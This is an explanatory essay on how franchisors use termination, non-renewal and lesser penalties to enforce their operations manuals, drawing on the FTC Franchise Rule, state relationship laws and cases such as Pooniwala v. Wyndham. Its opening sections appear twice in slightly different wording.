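# Termination Rights and Franchise Relationship Laws: How Franchisors Enforce Their Operations Manuals

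## What is a franchisor's power to terminate, and what does it enforce?

In franchising, a company with a brand and a method of doing business, the franchisor, expands by licensing both to independent owners, the franchisees, who pay to run outlets under the brand. Fast-food restaurants are the familiar example, but hotels, hair salons, tax-preparation offices and fitness classes are franchised too. The franchisor's operations manual sets out how an outlet must operate, and the contract requires the franchisee to follow it. If the franchisee does not, the franchisor's last resort is to end the contract early or refuse to renew it when it expires.

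The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a franchise in its Franchise Rule, *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising* (2007). An arrangement is a franchise if it meets three tests, whatever the parties call it. The buyer gets the right to run a business or sell goods under the seller's trademark. The seller has authority to exert significant control over how the buyer operates, or promises significant help with it. The buyer must pay the seller something to start. A firm that licenses its logo to a restaurant but neither controls nor helps with what goes on in the kitchen is therefore not a franchisor under the rule.

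### Who owns what, and who pays whom

McDonald's is a useful example because it publishes a good deal about its franchise arrangements. It had 45,356 restaurants at the end of 2025, and independent operators ran about 95 per cent of them, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator. Under its conventional franchise, McDonald's generally owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them, while the franchisee pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor. Under its developmental licence, the operator provides all the capital, including for the real estate. A franchisee who "owns" an outlet therefore owns the business and its equipment, but never the brand and often not the building.

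A franchisee pays an initial fee, but most of the money at risk is what the franchisee spends on getting the outlet open and running. McDonald's *Franchise Disclosure Document* (2017) put the initial fee for a traditional restaurant at $45,000, roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the total investment needed to open one, which was between about $1.03 million and $2.18 million. By July 2024 that total had risen to between $1.5 million and $2.7 million, according to the magazine Entrepreneur.

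After opening, a conventional McDonald's franchisee makes continuing payments of rent and a royalty, both set as a percentage of sales, with a minimum rent. The franchisor therefore earns more when the outlet sells more, whatever it costs to make those sales. The franchisee earns what remains after wages, supplies, rent and royalty, so it keeps every dollar it saves on costs.

The contract runs for a fixed term, generally 20 years at McDonald's. The lawyers Fournaris and Burstein (2019) say that terms typically run 5 to 20 years before any renewal, and that the franchisee usually has no right to end the contract early. The franchisor can end it early under conditions set out in the contract.

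### Free-riding

Suppose one outlet of a large chain stands beside a motorway exit, where most customers are drivers who will never stop there again. Its owner halves the cleaners' hours, which saves $20,000 a year but leaves the tables and toilets dirty. A few drivers turn round at the door, which costs the owner $5,000 in profit. Many more eat there but avoid the chain at later exits. This costs the other outlets $40,000 in profit, spread too thinly for any one owner to trace. The owner who cut the cleaning is $15,000 better off, but the chain's outlets as a whole are $25,000 worse off. The franchisor also loses royalties on the meals that drivers did not buy.

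The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Economists call it free-riding when an owner saves money by lowering standards while most of the damage falls on the shared brand. Even an honest and competent owner might do this, because cutting the cleaning made financial sense for the outlet. The temptation is weaker in a small town, where the same people come back every week. A dirty restaurant there loses its own customers, so its owner has reason to keep the floor clean whatever the franchisor thinks.

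If the franchisor owned the motorway restaurant, it could tell the manager to restore the cleaners' hours, and replace a manager who refused. It cannot do this in a franchised outlet, because the manager and the cleaners work for the franchisee. McDonald's presents this as an attraction of the model, saying that franchisees are their own employers and keep control over all employment matters, marketing and prices. The company directly employs a little over 150,000 people, while more than two million work in its franchised restaurants.

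A franchisor also has a legal reason to keep its distance from those workers. McDonald's warns investors that litigation or regulation over the legal distinction between the company and its franchisees, in employment law and elsewhere, could make it liable for what franchisees do. A franchisor that disciplined a franchisee's cleaners directly would presumably weaken its own defence in such a case. McDonald's does set some standards for how staff behave, on harassment and workplace violence, and these apply in every restaurant, franchised or not. But when staff at a franchised outlet fall short of the franchisor's standards, the franchisee has broken its contract, and the franchisor has to take the matter up with the franchisee.

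### How the manual becomes binding

A franchisor would struggle to write all its standards, including those for cleaning, into the contract at the start, for two reasons. First, conditions change during the contract. A restaurant owner who signed for twenty years in 2006 did so before anyone had to think about delivery apps. Second, much of what customers care about is hard to describe exactly. McDonald's contract has required franchisees to run the restaurant in a "good, clean, wholesome manner", and Holiday Inn's has required "efficient, courteous and high-quality service". Nobody can turn "courteous" into a list of acts that covers every guest. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

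Both phrases come from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Analysis of contract terms of 14 leading franchise systems*, a collection of clauses from 2014 contracts. The Center is a coalition of labour unions, and the collection supported a request for a federal investigation of franchising. The Center picked clauses to show how one-sided the contracts were, so the collection is a poor guide to the contracts as a whole, and some of the wording will have changed since. But it reproduces the clauses themselves, and the 14 chains include the ten largest by number of outlets. Together they had about 94,000 franchised outlets, nearly 14 per cent of the US total by the Center's count.

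The contracts made the manual part of the agreement by referring to it, and all 14 gave the franchisor some power to change it during the term. The contract of Jackson Hewitt, a tax-preparation chain, gave the manual's contents the same force as its own provisions, "just as if they were written on these pages". Taco Bell's covered the manual as it stood and as the company might amend it. At Jazzercise, which franchises fitness classes, a change bound franchisees as soon as the company uploaded it to its website. Jackson Hewitt could make changes that required franchisees to spend money or take on more labour.

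The contracts differed in how freely the franchisor could revise its rules. Comfort Inn could do so in its "sole discretion". Burger King had to believe, in good faith, that a change was desirable and reasonably necessary. Applebee's had to exercise reasonable business judgment and consider the financial burden on its franchisees. A franchisee can argue in court that the franchisor exceeded these limits, but the franchisor still makes the first decision.

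Once the manual is part of the contract, a dirty floor is a breach that can end the franchise. Burger King's contract listed failure to meet its standards of service, cleanliness, health and sanitation as good cause for termination. Subway could terminate on 90 days' written notice if a franchisee did not comply with the operations manual. McDonald's needed repeated breaches of lesser terms before it could terminate, but failure to keep the restaurant clean and up to the company's standards was a ground by itself.

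The FTC's rule requires the franchisor to disclose the manual's table of contents and the number of pages on each subject before the sale. The franchisor may omit even that if it offers the buyer a chance to look at the manual before the purchase. The federal rule therefore allows a buyer to sign a twenty-year agreement after seeing only a table of contents and page counts. Reading the whole manual would help only up to a point, since the franchisor can change it the following year.

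### Two ways to end a franchise, and two kinds of law

Termination ends the contract before its term expires, so the franchisee loses the remaining years. Non-renewal lets the contract lapse at the end of its term. The franchisee has had all the promised years by then, but may still lose a successful business they expected to keep. Under the eCFR text, franchisors must explain what "renewal" means in their system, including, where it applies, that the franchisee may have to sign a new contract with materially different terms.

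Franchisors must also report how many outlets left the system in each of the last three years, state by state. An exit counts as a termination only if the franchisor ended the contract early and gave the franchisee nothing in return. If the franchisor paid the franchisee or forgave a debt, the outlet counts as "reacquired". If an owner sells to another operator because termination looks likely, the sale counts as a transfer. The termination column therefore probably understates how often franchisors use their power.

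These reporting duties belong to disclosure law, which governs the sale of a franchise. The franchisor must give the buyer a disclosure document at least 14 calendar days before the buyer signs or pays anything. The document has 23 items, including a table on the franchise relationship with separate rows for termination without cause, termination with cause, and the defaults that the franchisee can and cannot cure. The cover page must warn that no government agency has verified the contents. These requirements concern what the buyer knows, so a contract that let the franchisor terminate without showing any reason would satisfy the FTC's rule if the franchisor disclosed that power.

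Relationship laws govern the franchise once it exists. About twenty US states have them, and they typically require good cause for termination and give the franchisee notice and time to fix the problem. *Franchise Relationship Laws* (Krug, Couch and Buterick, 2026), a paper for the legal symposium of the International Franchise Association, the industry's trade body, explains that these laws can override the contract, so a franchisor whose contract allows immediate termination may still have to wait. The paper contrasts them with the FTC's rule, which does not override the contract and does not let a franchisee sue under it. Lieberstein et al. (2026), also practitioners, describe a layered system with the federal rule as the floor. On termination, that rule requires only disclosure, so a franchisee in a state without a relationship law has to rely on the contract and general contract law.

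### What the two sides say

Franchisors defend the power to terminate as protection for the brand, and so for every other franchisee. Taco Bell argued in its contract that strict conformity was vital "to the collective success of all Taco Bell franchisees", because all of them benefit when customers find the same food and service everywhere. The motorway example supports this argument, since the dirty restaurant hurts other owners most. They have no contract with its owner and cannot make him clean it, so they need the franchisor to be able to act.

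Franchisees and their allies reply that the same power lets the franchisor seize what the franchisee has built. Emerson and Meiselles argue in *U.S. Franchise Regulation as a Paradigm for the European Union* that franchisees depend on the franchisor for training and support throughout the contract, and have less bargaining power both before and after signing. Under the conventional McDonald's arrangement, the right to occupy the building comes with the franchise, so an owner who loses the franchise also loses the building and is left with kitchen equipment and nowhere to use it. The franchisor can then hand a working restaurant with established customers to somebody else. Krug and colleagues, though writing for the industry's own association, say one purpose of the relationship laws is to prevent "wrongful opportunistic behavior" by franchisors.

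The Strategic Organizing Center goes further and claims that the clauses it collected, taken together, allow termination "virtually at will". That seems to me to overstate what the contracts say, since most gave the franchisee notice, and often a month or more to correct an ordinary breach.

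## What is a franchisor's power to terminate, and what does it enforce?

A franchisor expands its business by licensing its brand and method of doing business to independent owners, called franchisees, who pay to run outlets under the brand. Fast-food restaurants are the familiar example, but hotels, hair salons, tax-preparation offices and fitness classes are also franchised. The franchisor's operations manual sets out how an outlet must operate, and the contract requires the franchisee to follow it. If the franchisee does not, the franchisor's last resort is to end the contract early or refuse to renew it when it expires.

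The Federal Trade Commission's Franchise Rule, *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising* (2007), defines a franchise under US federal law as an arrangement that meets three tests, whatever the parties call it. The buyer gets the right to run a business or sell goods under the seller's trademark. The seller has authority to exert significant control over how the buyer operates, or gives significant help with it. The buyer must pay the seller in order to start. A firm that licenses its logo to a restaurant, but neither controls nor helps with how the restaurant is run, is therefore not a franchisor under the rule.

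### Who owns what, and who pays whom

McDonald's, for example, had 45,356 restaurants at the end of 2025, about 95 per cent of them run by independent operators, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Under its conventional franchise, McDonald's generally owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them, while the franchisee pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor. Under a developmental licence, the operator provides the capital, including for real estate. A franchisee who is said to "own" an outlet therefore owns the business and its equipment, but never the brand and often not the building.

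A franchisee pays an initial fee to join, but most of the money it puts at risk goes into getting the outlet open and running. McDonald's *Franchise Disclosure Document* (2017) listed an initial fee of $45,000 for a traditional restaurant, roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the total investment of about $1.03 million to $2.18 million. By July 2024 the total had risen to between $1.5 million and $2.7 million, according to the magazine Entrepreneur.

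After the outlet opens, a conventional McDonald's franchisee pays rent and a royalty, both a percentage of sales, with a minimum rent. The franchisor therefore earns more when the outlet sells more, whatever it costs to make those sales. The franchisee earns what remains after wages, supplies, rent and royalty, and so keeps every dollar saved on costs.

A franchise contract runs for a fixed term, generally 20 years at McDonald's. The lawyers Fournaris and Burstein (2019) write that the term is typically 5 to 20 years, before any renewal, and that the franchisee typically has no right to end the contract. The franchisor can end it under conditions set out in the contract.

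### Free-riding

Suppose one outlet of a large chain stands beside a motorway exit, where most customers are drivers who will never stop there again. Its owner halves the cleaners' hours and saves $20,000 a year, and the tables and toilets get dirty. A few drivers see this and leave, which costs the owner $5,000 in profit. Many more eat there but avoid the chain at later exits. This costs the other outlets a total of $40,000 in profit, spread across so many of them that no single owner could trace the loss. The owner of the dirty restaurant is $15,000 better off, but the chain's owners as a group are $25,000 worse off. The franchisor also loses its royalties on the meals those drivers would have bought.

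The figures are imaginary, but they illustrate a common problem that economists call free-riding, in which an owner saves money by lowering standards while the shared brand bears most of the damage. Even an honest, competent owner may do this, because cutting the cleaning made financial sense for the outlet itself. The temptation is weaker in a small town, where the same people come back every week. A dirty restaurant there loses its own customers, so its owner has reason to keep the floor clean even without pressure from the franchisor.

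If the franchisor owned the motorway restaurant, it could tell the manager to restore the cleaners' hours, and replace the manager if they refused. It cannot do this in a franchised outlet because the manager and the cleaners work for the franchisee. McDonald's presents this as an attraction of the model, saying that franchisees are their own employers and keep control over all employment matters, marketing and prices. The company itself employs a little over 150,000 people, while more than two million work in its franchised restaurants.

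A franchisor also has a legal motive for keeping its distance from those workers. McDonald's warns investors that litigation or regulation over the legal distinction between the company and its franchisees, in employment law and elsewhere, could make it liable for what franchisees do. A franchisor that disciplined a franchisee's cleaners directly would presumably weaken its own defence in such a case. The separation is incomplete, since McDonald's standards on harassment and workplace violence apply in every restaurant, franchised or not. But when the staff of a franchised outlet fall short of the franchisor's standards, the franchisee has broken its contract, and the franchisor has to take the matter up with the franchisee.

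### How the manual becomes binding

A franchisor cannot write its cleaning standards, and all its others, fully into the contract at the start. One reason is that circumstances change during the contract. A restaurant owner who signed for twenty years in 2006 signed before anyone had to think about delivery apps. Another reason is that much of what customers care about is hard to describe exactly. McDonald's contract has required franchisees to run the restaurant in a "good, clean, wholesome manner", and Holiday Inn's has required "efficient, courteous and high-quality service", but nobody can turn "courteous" into a list of acts that covers every guest. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

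Both phrases come from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Analysis of contract terms of 14 leading franchise systems*, a collection of clauses from 2014 contracts. The Center is a coalition of labour unions, and the collection supported a request for a federal investigation of franchising. The Center picked clauses to show how one-sided the contracts were, so the collection is a poor guide to the contracts as a whole, and some of the wording will have changed since. But it reproduces the clauses themselves, and the 14 chains include the ten largest by number of outlets. Together the 14 had about 94,000 franchised outlets, nearly 14 per cent of the US total by the Center's count.

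Franchisors get around this problem by making the manual part of the contract and keeping the right to change it. The contract of Jackson Hewitt, a tax-preparation chain, gave the manual's contents the same force as its own provisions, "just as if they were written on these pages". Taco Bell's contract covered the existing manual and any changes the company might make to it. All 14 contracts gave the franchisor some power to change the manual during the term. At Jazzercise, which franchises fitness classes, a change bound franchisees as soon as the company uploaded it to its website. Jackson Hewitt could make changes that required franchisees to spend money or take on more labour.

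The contracts differed in how freely the franchisor could change its rules. Comfort Inn could revise them in its "sole discretion". Burger King had to believe, in good faith, that a change was desirable and reasonably necessary. Applebee's had to exercise reasonable business judgment and consider the financial burden on its franchisees. A franchisee can argue in court that the franchisor exceeded these limits, but the franchisor makes the first decision.

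Once the manual is part of the contract, a franchisee who leaves the floor dirty is in breach and can lose the franchise. Burger King's contract listed failure to meet its standards of service, cleanliness, health and sanitation as good cause for termination. Subway could terminate on 90 days' written notice if a franchisee did not comply with the operations manual. McDonald's was somewhat more lenient about lesser terms, requiring repeated breaches, but failure to keep the restaurant clean and up to the company's standards was a ground by itself.

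A buyer may see little of the manual before signing. Under the FTC's rule, the franchisor must disclose the manual's table of contents and the number of pages on each subject, but it may omit even these if it offers the buyer a chance to look at the manual before the purchase. The federal rule therefore allows a buyer to commit to twenty years after seeing only a table of contents and page counts. Reading the whole manual would give the buyer limited protection, since the franchisor can change it the following year.

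### Two ways to end a franchise, and two kinds of law

Termination ends the contract before its term expires, so the franchisee loses the remaining years. Non-renewal lets the contract lapse at the end of its term, but the franchisee may still lose a successful business. Under the eCFR text, franchisors must explain what "renewal" means in their system and, where it applies, state that the franchisee may have to sign a new contract on materially different terms.

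Franchisors must also report how many outlets left the system in each of the last three years, state by state. An exit counts as a termination only if the franchisor ended the contract early and gave the franchisee nothing in return. If the franchisor paid the franchisee or forgave a debt, the outlet counts as "reacquired". If an owner sells to another operator because termination looks likely, the exit counts as a transfer. The termination column therefore probably understates how often franchisors use their power to terminate.

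These reporting duties belong to disclosure law, which governs the sale of a franchise. The franchisor must give the buyer a disclosure document at least 14 calendar days before the buyer signs or pays anything. One of its 23 items is a table on the franchise relationship, with separate rows for termination without cause, termination with cause, and the defaults that the franchisee can and cannot cure. The cover page must warn that no government agency has verified the contents. These requirements concern what the buyer knows, so a franchisor whose contract allowed termination without cause would comply with the FTC's rule as long as it disclosed this.

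About twenty US states have relationship laws, which govern a franchise once it exists. Under these laws, a franchisor typically needs good cause to terminate and must give the franchisee notice and time to fix the problem. *Franchise Relationship Laws* (Krug, Couch and Buterick, 2026), a paper for the legal symposium of the International Franchise Association, the industry's trade body, explains that these laws can override the contract, so a franchisor whose contract allows immediate termination may still have to wait, whereas the FTC's rule does not override the contract and a franchisee cannot sue under it. Lieberstein et al. (2026), also practitioners, describe a layered system in which the federal rule is the floor. That rule is about disclosure, so it gives franchisees very little protection against termination. In a state without a relationship law, a franchisee has to rely on the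 contract and general contract law.

### What the two sides say

Franchisors defend the power to terminate as protection for the brand, and so for every other franchisee. Taco Bell's contract said strict conformity was vital "to the collective success of all Taco Bell franchisees", because all of them benefit when customers find the same food and service everywhere. In the motorway case, the people who lose most from the dirty restaurant are indeed other owners. They need the franchisor to be able to act because they have no contract with the restaurant's owner and cannot make him clean it.

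Franchisees and their allies reply that the same power lets the franchisor seize what the franchisee has built. Emerson and Meiselles, in *U.S. Franchise Regulation as a Paradigm for the European Union*, argue that franchisees depend on the franchisor for training and support throughout the contract, and bargain from the weaker position both before and after signing. Under the conventional McDonald's arrangement, the right to occupy the building comes with the franchise, so an owner who loses the franchise keeps the kitchen equipment but loses the premises. The franchisor can then hand a working restaurant with an established trade to somebody else. Even Krug and colleagues, writing for the industry's own association, say that one purpose of the relationship laws is to prevent "wrongful opportunistic behavior" by franchisors.

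The Strategic Organizing Center claims that the clauses it collected, in combination, allow termination "virtually at will". This overstates what the contracts say, since most gave the franchisee notice, and often a month or more to correct an ordinary breach. The claim is closer to the truth about who holds the discretion. The franchisor writes the standards, can raise them mid-term, sends the inspector and decides whether to forgive a breach. Every owner probably breaches a long manual somewhere. A franchisor can send the same notice under the same clause whether it is removing the owner of a dirty restaurant or using a dirty floor as a pretext for taking over a profitable one, and a judge may find it hard to tell which.

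## How does a failed inspection lead to the loss of a franchise?

One failed inspection rarely ends a franchise. Before a franchisee loses the franchise, the franchisor usually sends several letters, allows time to fix the problems and inspects again. Percy and Dinaz Pooniwala went through this at two Minnesota hotels they ran under Wyndham group brands. They sued to stop the terminations, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's ruling, *Pooniwala et al v. Wyndham Worldwide, Inc. et al* (2014), records the dates, the scores and each side's claims.

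### From the inspection to the notice of termination

The Pooniwalas bought a Super 8 in Roseville for about $4.3 million in 2007 and a Travelodge in Burnsville for about $2.7 million in 2008. Both franchise agreements required them to meet the brand's standards and let the franchisor send inspectors to check, in Travelodge's case as often as it liked. Objecting to such visits may not help a franchisee. *New Jersey Court Holds That Hotel Franchisor Properly Terminated Franchise Agreement*, a case note by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes a 2009 dispute in which Ramada franchisees said the company had inspected them unfairly to put them in default. The court held that their contract allowed unlimited and unannounced inspections.

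Wyndham's inspectors scored each hotel as a percentage, with 70 as the pass mark. According to the franchisors, the Super 8 failed six inspections in a row from January 2012 and the Travelodge eight in a row from November 2010. After each failure, the owners received a letter with their score, giving them 60 days to fix the problems before the franchisor would declare a default and warning that termination could follow.

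By the autumn of 2013 those letters made a thick file, which a franchisor needs if it expects to go to court. Whether a bathroom is clean enough is more a matter of opinion than whether a royalty has been paid, so *Roadmap for the Default and Termination Process* (Marchiano, Plattner and Vines, 2012) recommends supporting this kind of default with documents or photographs. *Handling Franchise Defaults and Terminations* (Huelin and Diller, 2025) suggests starting earlier, with regular meetings where finance staff, who see late payments, compare notes with field staff, who see dirty kitchens. It also suggests a warning letter or an improvement plan before any formal default. The warning may solve the problem, or the franchisee's reply may show that the franchisor has its facts wrong. If neither happens, the franchisor has another document for its file. Both papers were written by practising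 lawyers, so their advice is a better guide to what a careful franchisor does than to what a typical one does.

The notice of default formally declares that the franchisee has broken the contract and gives the deadline for fixing the breach if the contract allows a cure. Lawyers disagree about whether to send one just as a warning. Barnes, who worked for Wyndham's hotel company, and Einbinder advise against it in *Franchise Defaults and Terminations* (2018) unless the franchisor is ready to terminate, because other franchisees will notice if nothing happens. Huelin and Diller see some use in a notice that the franchisor may not act on. Many contracts allow termination for repeated defaults, even if the franchisee cured each one, and old notices are good proof of repetition. They accept that if the franchisor doesn't act, the franchisee can argue that it has waived its right to enforce the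 term. A Florida court accepted that argument in 1997, after a restaurant franchisor had taken late payments for so long that the franchisee reasonably concluded they were not a default.

On 30 September 2013 the Pooniwalas received notices that both franchises would end in 90 days. Wyndham reinspected the hotels in December. The owners said that the Super 8 passed with 74.55 per cent, and that Wyndham then told them the housekeeping section had brought the final score down to 63.16. At the Travelodge, a fire on 3 December damaged more than three-quarters of the rooms. The city closed the building, but Wyndham still inspected it. The owners said no hotel could pass in that state, and Wyndham said it had left the fire-damaged areas out of the assessment. On 27 December Wyndham confirmed both terminations, which took effect two days later. By then the Super 8 had failed six inspections over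 almost two years, and the Travelodge had failed eight over more than three years.

A franchisor with good grounds for termination can still lose if it does not follow the notice procedure in the contract or in state law. Marchiano and colleagues cite a 2011 case in which a court temporarily stopped Domino's from terminating a franchisee because the company's emailed notices of breach were flawed.

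### The Pooniwalas in court

The Pooniwalas said the inspections were a pretext. Their third hotel, a Ramada, had closed after its roof collapsed, and the bank repossessed it in June 2011. Ramada, another Wyndham brand, sued them over it in July 2013, and the termination notices for the other two hotels arrived about two months later. The owners claimed Wyndham employees had told them in confidence that their troubles would not end until they paid what they owed on the Ramada. They also said Wyndham inspected the Super 8 every two or three months, at $1,700 a visit, but inspected other hotels only every 18 to 24 months.

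The owners asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept both franchises in force until trial. Judge Donovan Frank had to consider whether they would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compared with the harm an injunction would do to Wyndham, how likely they were to win at trial, and what the public interest required. He accepted that the owners were losing customers and goodwill that damages could not replace. But he found that Wyndham would suffer if its names stayed on hotels that kept failing inspections, and he thought the public interest favoured neither side.

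The remaining question was who would probably win. Minnesota's franchise law requires good cause for termination, which includes a failure to comply substantially with the franchisor's material and reasonable requirements. The judge thought the long run of failed inspections made good cause likely. He doubted the retaliation claim, partly because Wyndham was still letting the Pooniwalas correct quality failures at another of their hotels. The dates support him on the Travelodge, which began failing inspections seven months before the Wyndham group sent the termination letter for the Ramada. The Super 8's failures all came after that letter, so those dates do not help either side much.

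The judge refused the injunction, but said the factors weighed only "slightly" against the owners and that they had probably shown enough for their claims to survive a motion to dismiss. He ordered both sides to a settlement conference and did not decide whether the terminations were lawful. *Enforcing Quality Standards in Hotel Franchise Agreements*, by the law firm Whiteford, presents the case as a model of how to terminate. It says the court ordered the franchisee to carry out duties such as removing the signs, but the judge's order contains no such instruction.

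### After the franchise ends

A hotel owner who loses a franchise usually keeps the hotel and runs it under another name. The contract requires the owner to remove the franchisor's name and pay any outstanding fees. It often also requires liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance to compensate the franchisor for an early end to the contract. Lathrop GPM's *New Jersey Federal Court Enters Default Judgment Against Franchisee* reports a 2025 award of $462,464 in such damages, plus $117,907 in interest, against the operator of a La Quinta hotel whose contract ran until 2038. It is doubtful that the Pooniwalas would owe the hundreds of thousands of dollars in liquidated damages that Whiteford expected, because Minnesota's franchise law prohibits such clauses, according to the law firm Buchalter's *La Quinta Franchising LLC v. Alsbury Hospitality, Inc* (2025). However, a franchisor may be able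 to avoid the prohibition if the contract chooses another state's law.

Many contracts also contain a non-compete clause, which bars the former franchisee from running a similar business, usually for a limited time and in a limited area. Franchisors cannot count on enforcing it. California invalidates most such clauses, and courts elsewhere may reject overly broad ones. Harford, Kalmanson and Patel (2024) describe a case in which Liberty, a tax-preparation chain, asked a court to enforce a non-compete and other duties against a former franchisee before trial. The trial court refused and the appeals court agreed, because Liberty was seeking most of what it was suing for and had not met the unusually high standard for winning that before trial.

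If the former franchisee keeps using the brand, the franchisor has to sue. A Baymont franchisee in Kentucky refused to install new technology, lost the franchise and then kept the Baymont signs up. The franchisor won unpaid royalties and $111,000 in liquidated damages, among other sums, after spending nearly $400,000 on legal fees, according to Baker Donelson's *Technology Upgrade Refusal and Busted Transfer Produce Large Recoveries for Hotel Franchisors* (2008). A franchisor that wants a quick order also has to act quickly. Lathrop GPM's *The Franchise Memorandum* notes that a federal court in Nebraska refused to restrain a former licensee because the licensor had waited too long to ask. A former franchisee who ignores a court order risks penalties for contempt, as happened to a former Core Progression franchisee in Colorado.

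### Defaults that cannot be cured, and termination at will

An owner can clean a dirty room or pay a late royalty, so contracts usually allow time for both. Abandoning the business or committing a serious crime is harder to undo. Days Inn's contract with one hotel let the company terminate immediately if the owner stopped operating it as a Days Inn, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Jersey Federal Court Enters Default Judgment for Hotel Franchisor*. Where a statute protects the franchisee, even a criminal conviction may not be enough to justify termination. Marchiano and colleagues describe a New Jersey case in which the majority owner of an IHOP franchise had been convicted of endangering a child. The court held that IHOP could not terminate the franchise for this because the crime was not directly related to the restaurant.

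Contracts often treat repeated default as a separate ground for termination. Without it, an owner could let standards slip, clean up within the cure period and then let them slip again, and the franchisor could never terminate. The owner could continue the free-riding described earlier with only an occasional week of thorough cleaning.

The law-and-economics scholars Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein say that most franchise contracts allow termination at will, meaning without any reason. The two Wyndham contracts do not fit this description well. Travelodge could terminate if the owners were in default and its notice specified the default. Super 8's contract was looser. It required written notice with reasons, but failure to cure a default was only one possible reason. Burger King, Subway and McDonald's also listed grounds in the 2014 contracts described earlier. Marchiano and colleagues write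 that franchisors generally terminate without cause only in very limited circumstances, perhaps because franchisees invest so much, whereas distributorship agreements often allow it. Barnes and Einbinder doubt that a franchisor could get buyers to accept a contract that let it declare a default whenever it pleased, and warn that some courts might refuse to enforce one.

The claim more plausibly describes how much freedom the listed grounds leave franchisors in practice, since almost every owner breaches a long manual somewhere. In *Dayan v. McDonald's* (1984), which Huelin and Diller discuss, an Illinois court held that if a franchisor has good cause, its motives do not matter. But a franchisor that needs a ground still has to find a real breach, document it and often wait while the franchisee fixes it, none of which it would have to do if it could terminate at will.

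### Penalties short of termination

A franchisor can also punish a franchisee without ending the contract. Hilton can remove a hotel from its advertising, suspend it from the reservation service, disable the software it supplies or charge extra fees, according to Kurtz (2026), in *Hilton Franchisee Gets Iced*. Suspension from the reservation service is severe because many guests book through the brand's website or telephone line. The Pooniwalas had bought another Roseville hotel, a former Days Inn, and Wyndham refused them a franchise for it. They estimated that the hotel lost 20 to 25 per cent of its guests after Wyndham removed it from the reservation systems. They also claimed that owners had to pay $4,000 to be reinstated after a suspension, and that Wyndham sent callers who wanted a blocked hotel to other franchisees.

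These penalties have an advantage over termination because the franchisor can reverse them when the owner complies. But a hotel that loses its bookings may fail before any cure period runs out, so a suspension can do much of the same damage as a termination without following the same procedure. Courts have reached different results. Buchalter (2026) reports a case in which a court made a hotel franchisor restore a franchisee's access to reservation systems and release money it had withheld. Lathrop GPM's *New Mexico Federal Court Denies Franchisees' Request* describes a court that refused to help franchisees who had repeatedly failed to pay Wyndham, even though it found that reinstating them would do Wyndham little if any harm.

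Hilton moved much faster in January 2026 against a Hampton Inn in Lakeville, Minnesota, which had refused rooms to federal immigration officers. On Monday 5 January, Hilton and the hotel's operator both said they had dealt with the matter, but a video then appeared to show the front desk still turning officers away. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Hilton removes Minnesota hotel from chain for refusing to house ICE agents* (2026) reported that Hilton dropped the hotel the next day, and Fox Business' *Hilton tears down signs to sever ties with Minneapolis hotel* (2026) reported that the signs came down on Wednesday. NOTUS quoted Hilton as taking "immediate action to remove this hotel from our systems". Kurtz calls this a termination, but a franchisor can cut off the bookings and the brand before the contract formally ends, and Hilton's statement could describe either. A public scandal puts more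 pressure on a franchisor than a poor housekeeping score, and the hotel lost its place in the chain within two days, while Wyndham took years over the Pooniwalas' failed inspections.

### Why franchisors hold back

Termination stops the royalties, and the franchisor may not be able to recover them in court. Huelin and Diller cite a 1996 California ruling that denied a printing franchisor its lost future royalties, partly because its own decision to terminate had caused the loss. If a hotel pays $75,000 a year in royalties and the franchisor needs two years to replace it, the franchisor loses $150,000. A lawsuit as expensive as the Baymont one would cost more than twice that. Liquidated damages may cover some of this, if the former franchisee can pay.

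If the outlet closes after termination, customers may think worse of the brand and may not come back when a new owner reopens it. A franchisor that sublets the building to the franchisee loses that rent and still owes its own landlord. The former franchisee may also reopen as a competitor.

A terminated franchisee often sues or countersues. Jack in the Box terminated 49 franchise agreements with one Texas operator for operational failures and sued. The operator countersued, alleging that the company had persuaded it to spend millions on renovating the restaurants and then invented the default. In 2021 a federal judge let part of the counterclaim proceed without ruling on whether it was true, so the company had to defend its own conduct.

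Marchiano and colleagues think that a termination can warn other franchisees that the franchisor will not tolerate bad conduct, but that it can also damage morale or prompt some to leave. Prospective buyers will also see the termination in the disclosure document. A large chain can cope with losing an outlet more easily than a small one, because a single franchisee may provide a significant share of a small chain's income.

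For these reasons, franchisors' lawyers often recommend a workout, an agreement in which the franchisor postpones or forgives some payments, or gives the franchisee time to sell. In return, the franchisee typically admits the defaults and gives up any legal claims against the franchisor. A workout may suit both parties but leave other franchisees worse off, as the dirty motorway restaurant did. Because the franchisor pays to remove a bad franchisee, it may tolerate one for longer than the others would like.

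### How often franchisors terminate

The disclosure document lists each chain's terminations and non-renewals in Item 20, so a buyer can calculate that chain's termination rate. A chain that began the year with 1,000 franchised outlets and terminated 12 had a rate of 1.2 per cent. The table does not give a rate for franchising as a whole, and it leaves out owners who sold under pressure.

State rules give a rough idea of how many terminations regulators consider notable. In Maryland, a franchisor must treat it as a material change if it terminates 5 per cent of all its franchisees, or 10 per cent of those in the state, within three months. Hawaii and Wisconsin have much lower thresholds of five outlets or 1 per cent of the chain in three months, and they also count closures and non-renewals. These thresholds concern what buyers need to know, so they are weak evidence of how often terminations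 happen.

Even an exact termination rate would not show how often franchisors threaten termination. A chain that sent 500 default notices and terminated five owners would report only the five terminations. The other 495 owners might have fixed their problems because they feared losing the franchise, or the franchisor might have chosen not to enforce most of the notices.

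## Why would the threat of termination make a franchisee follow the manual?

Termination removes one bad owner at a time, and each removal costs the franchisor money. If it keeps up standards across a whole chain, it probably does so mostly because the remaining owners fear losing their franchises. Economists argue that franchisees follow the manual when they expect to lose the franchise for breaking the rules and the franchise is worth more to them than the money they could save by breaking them.

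### What the franchisee has to lose

Suppose a restaurant owner earns $90,000 a year from her franchise, after subtracting a normal return on the money she invested, and could earn the same by managing a hotel. She would lose little from termination apart from the trouble of changing jobs. If the restaurant earned her $130,000, termination would cost her $40,000 a year. Economists call that extra $40,000 economic rent.

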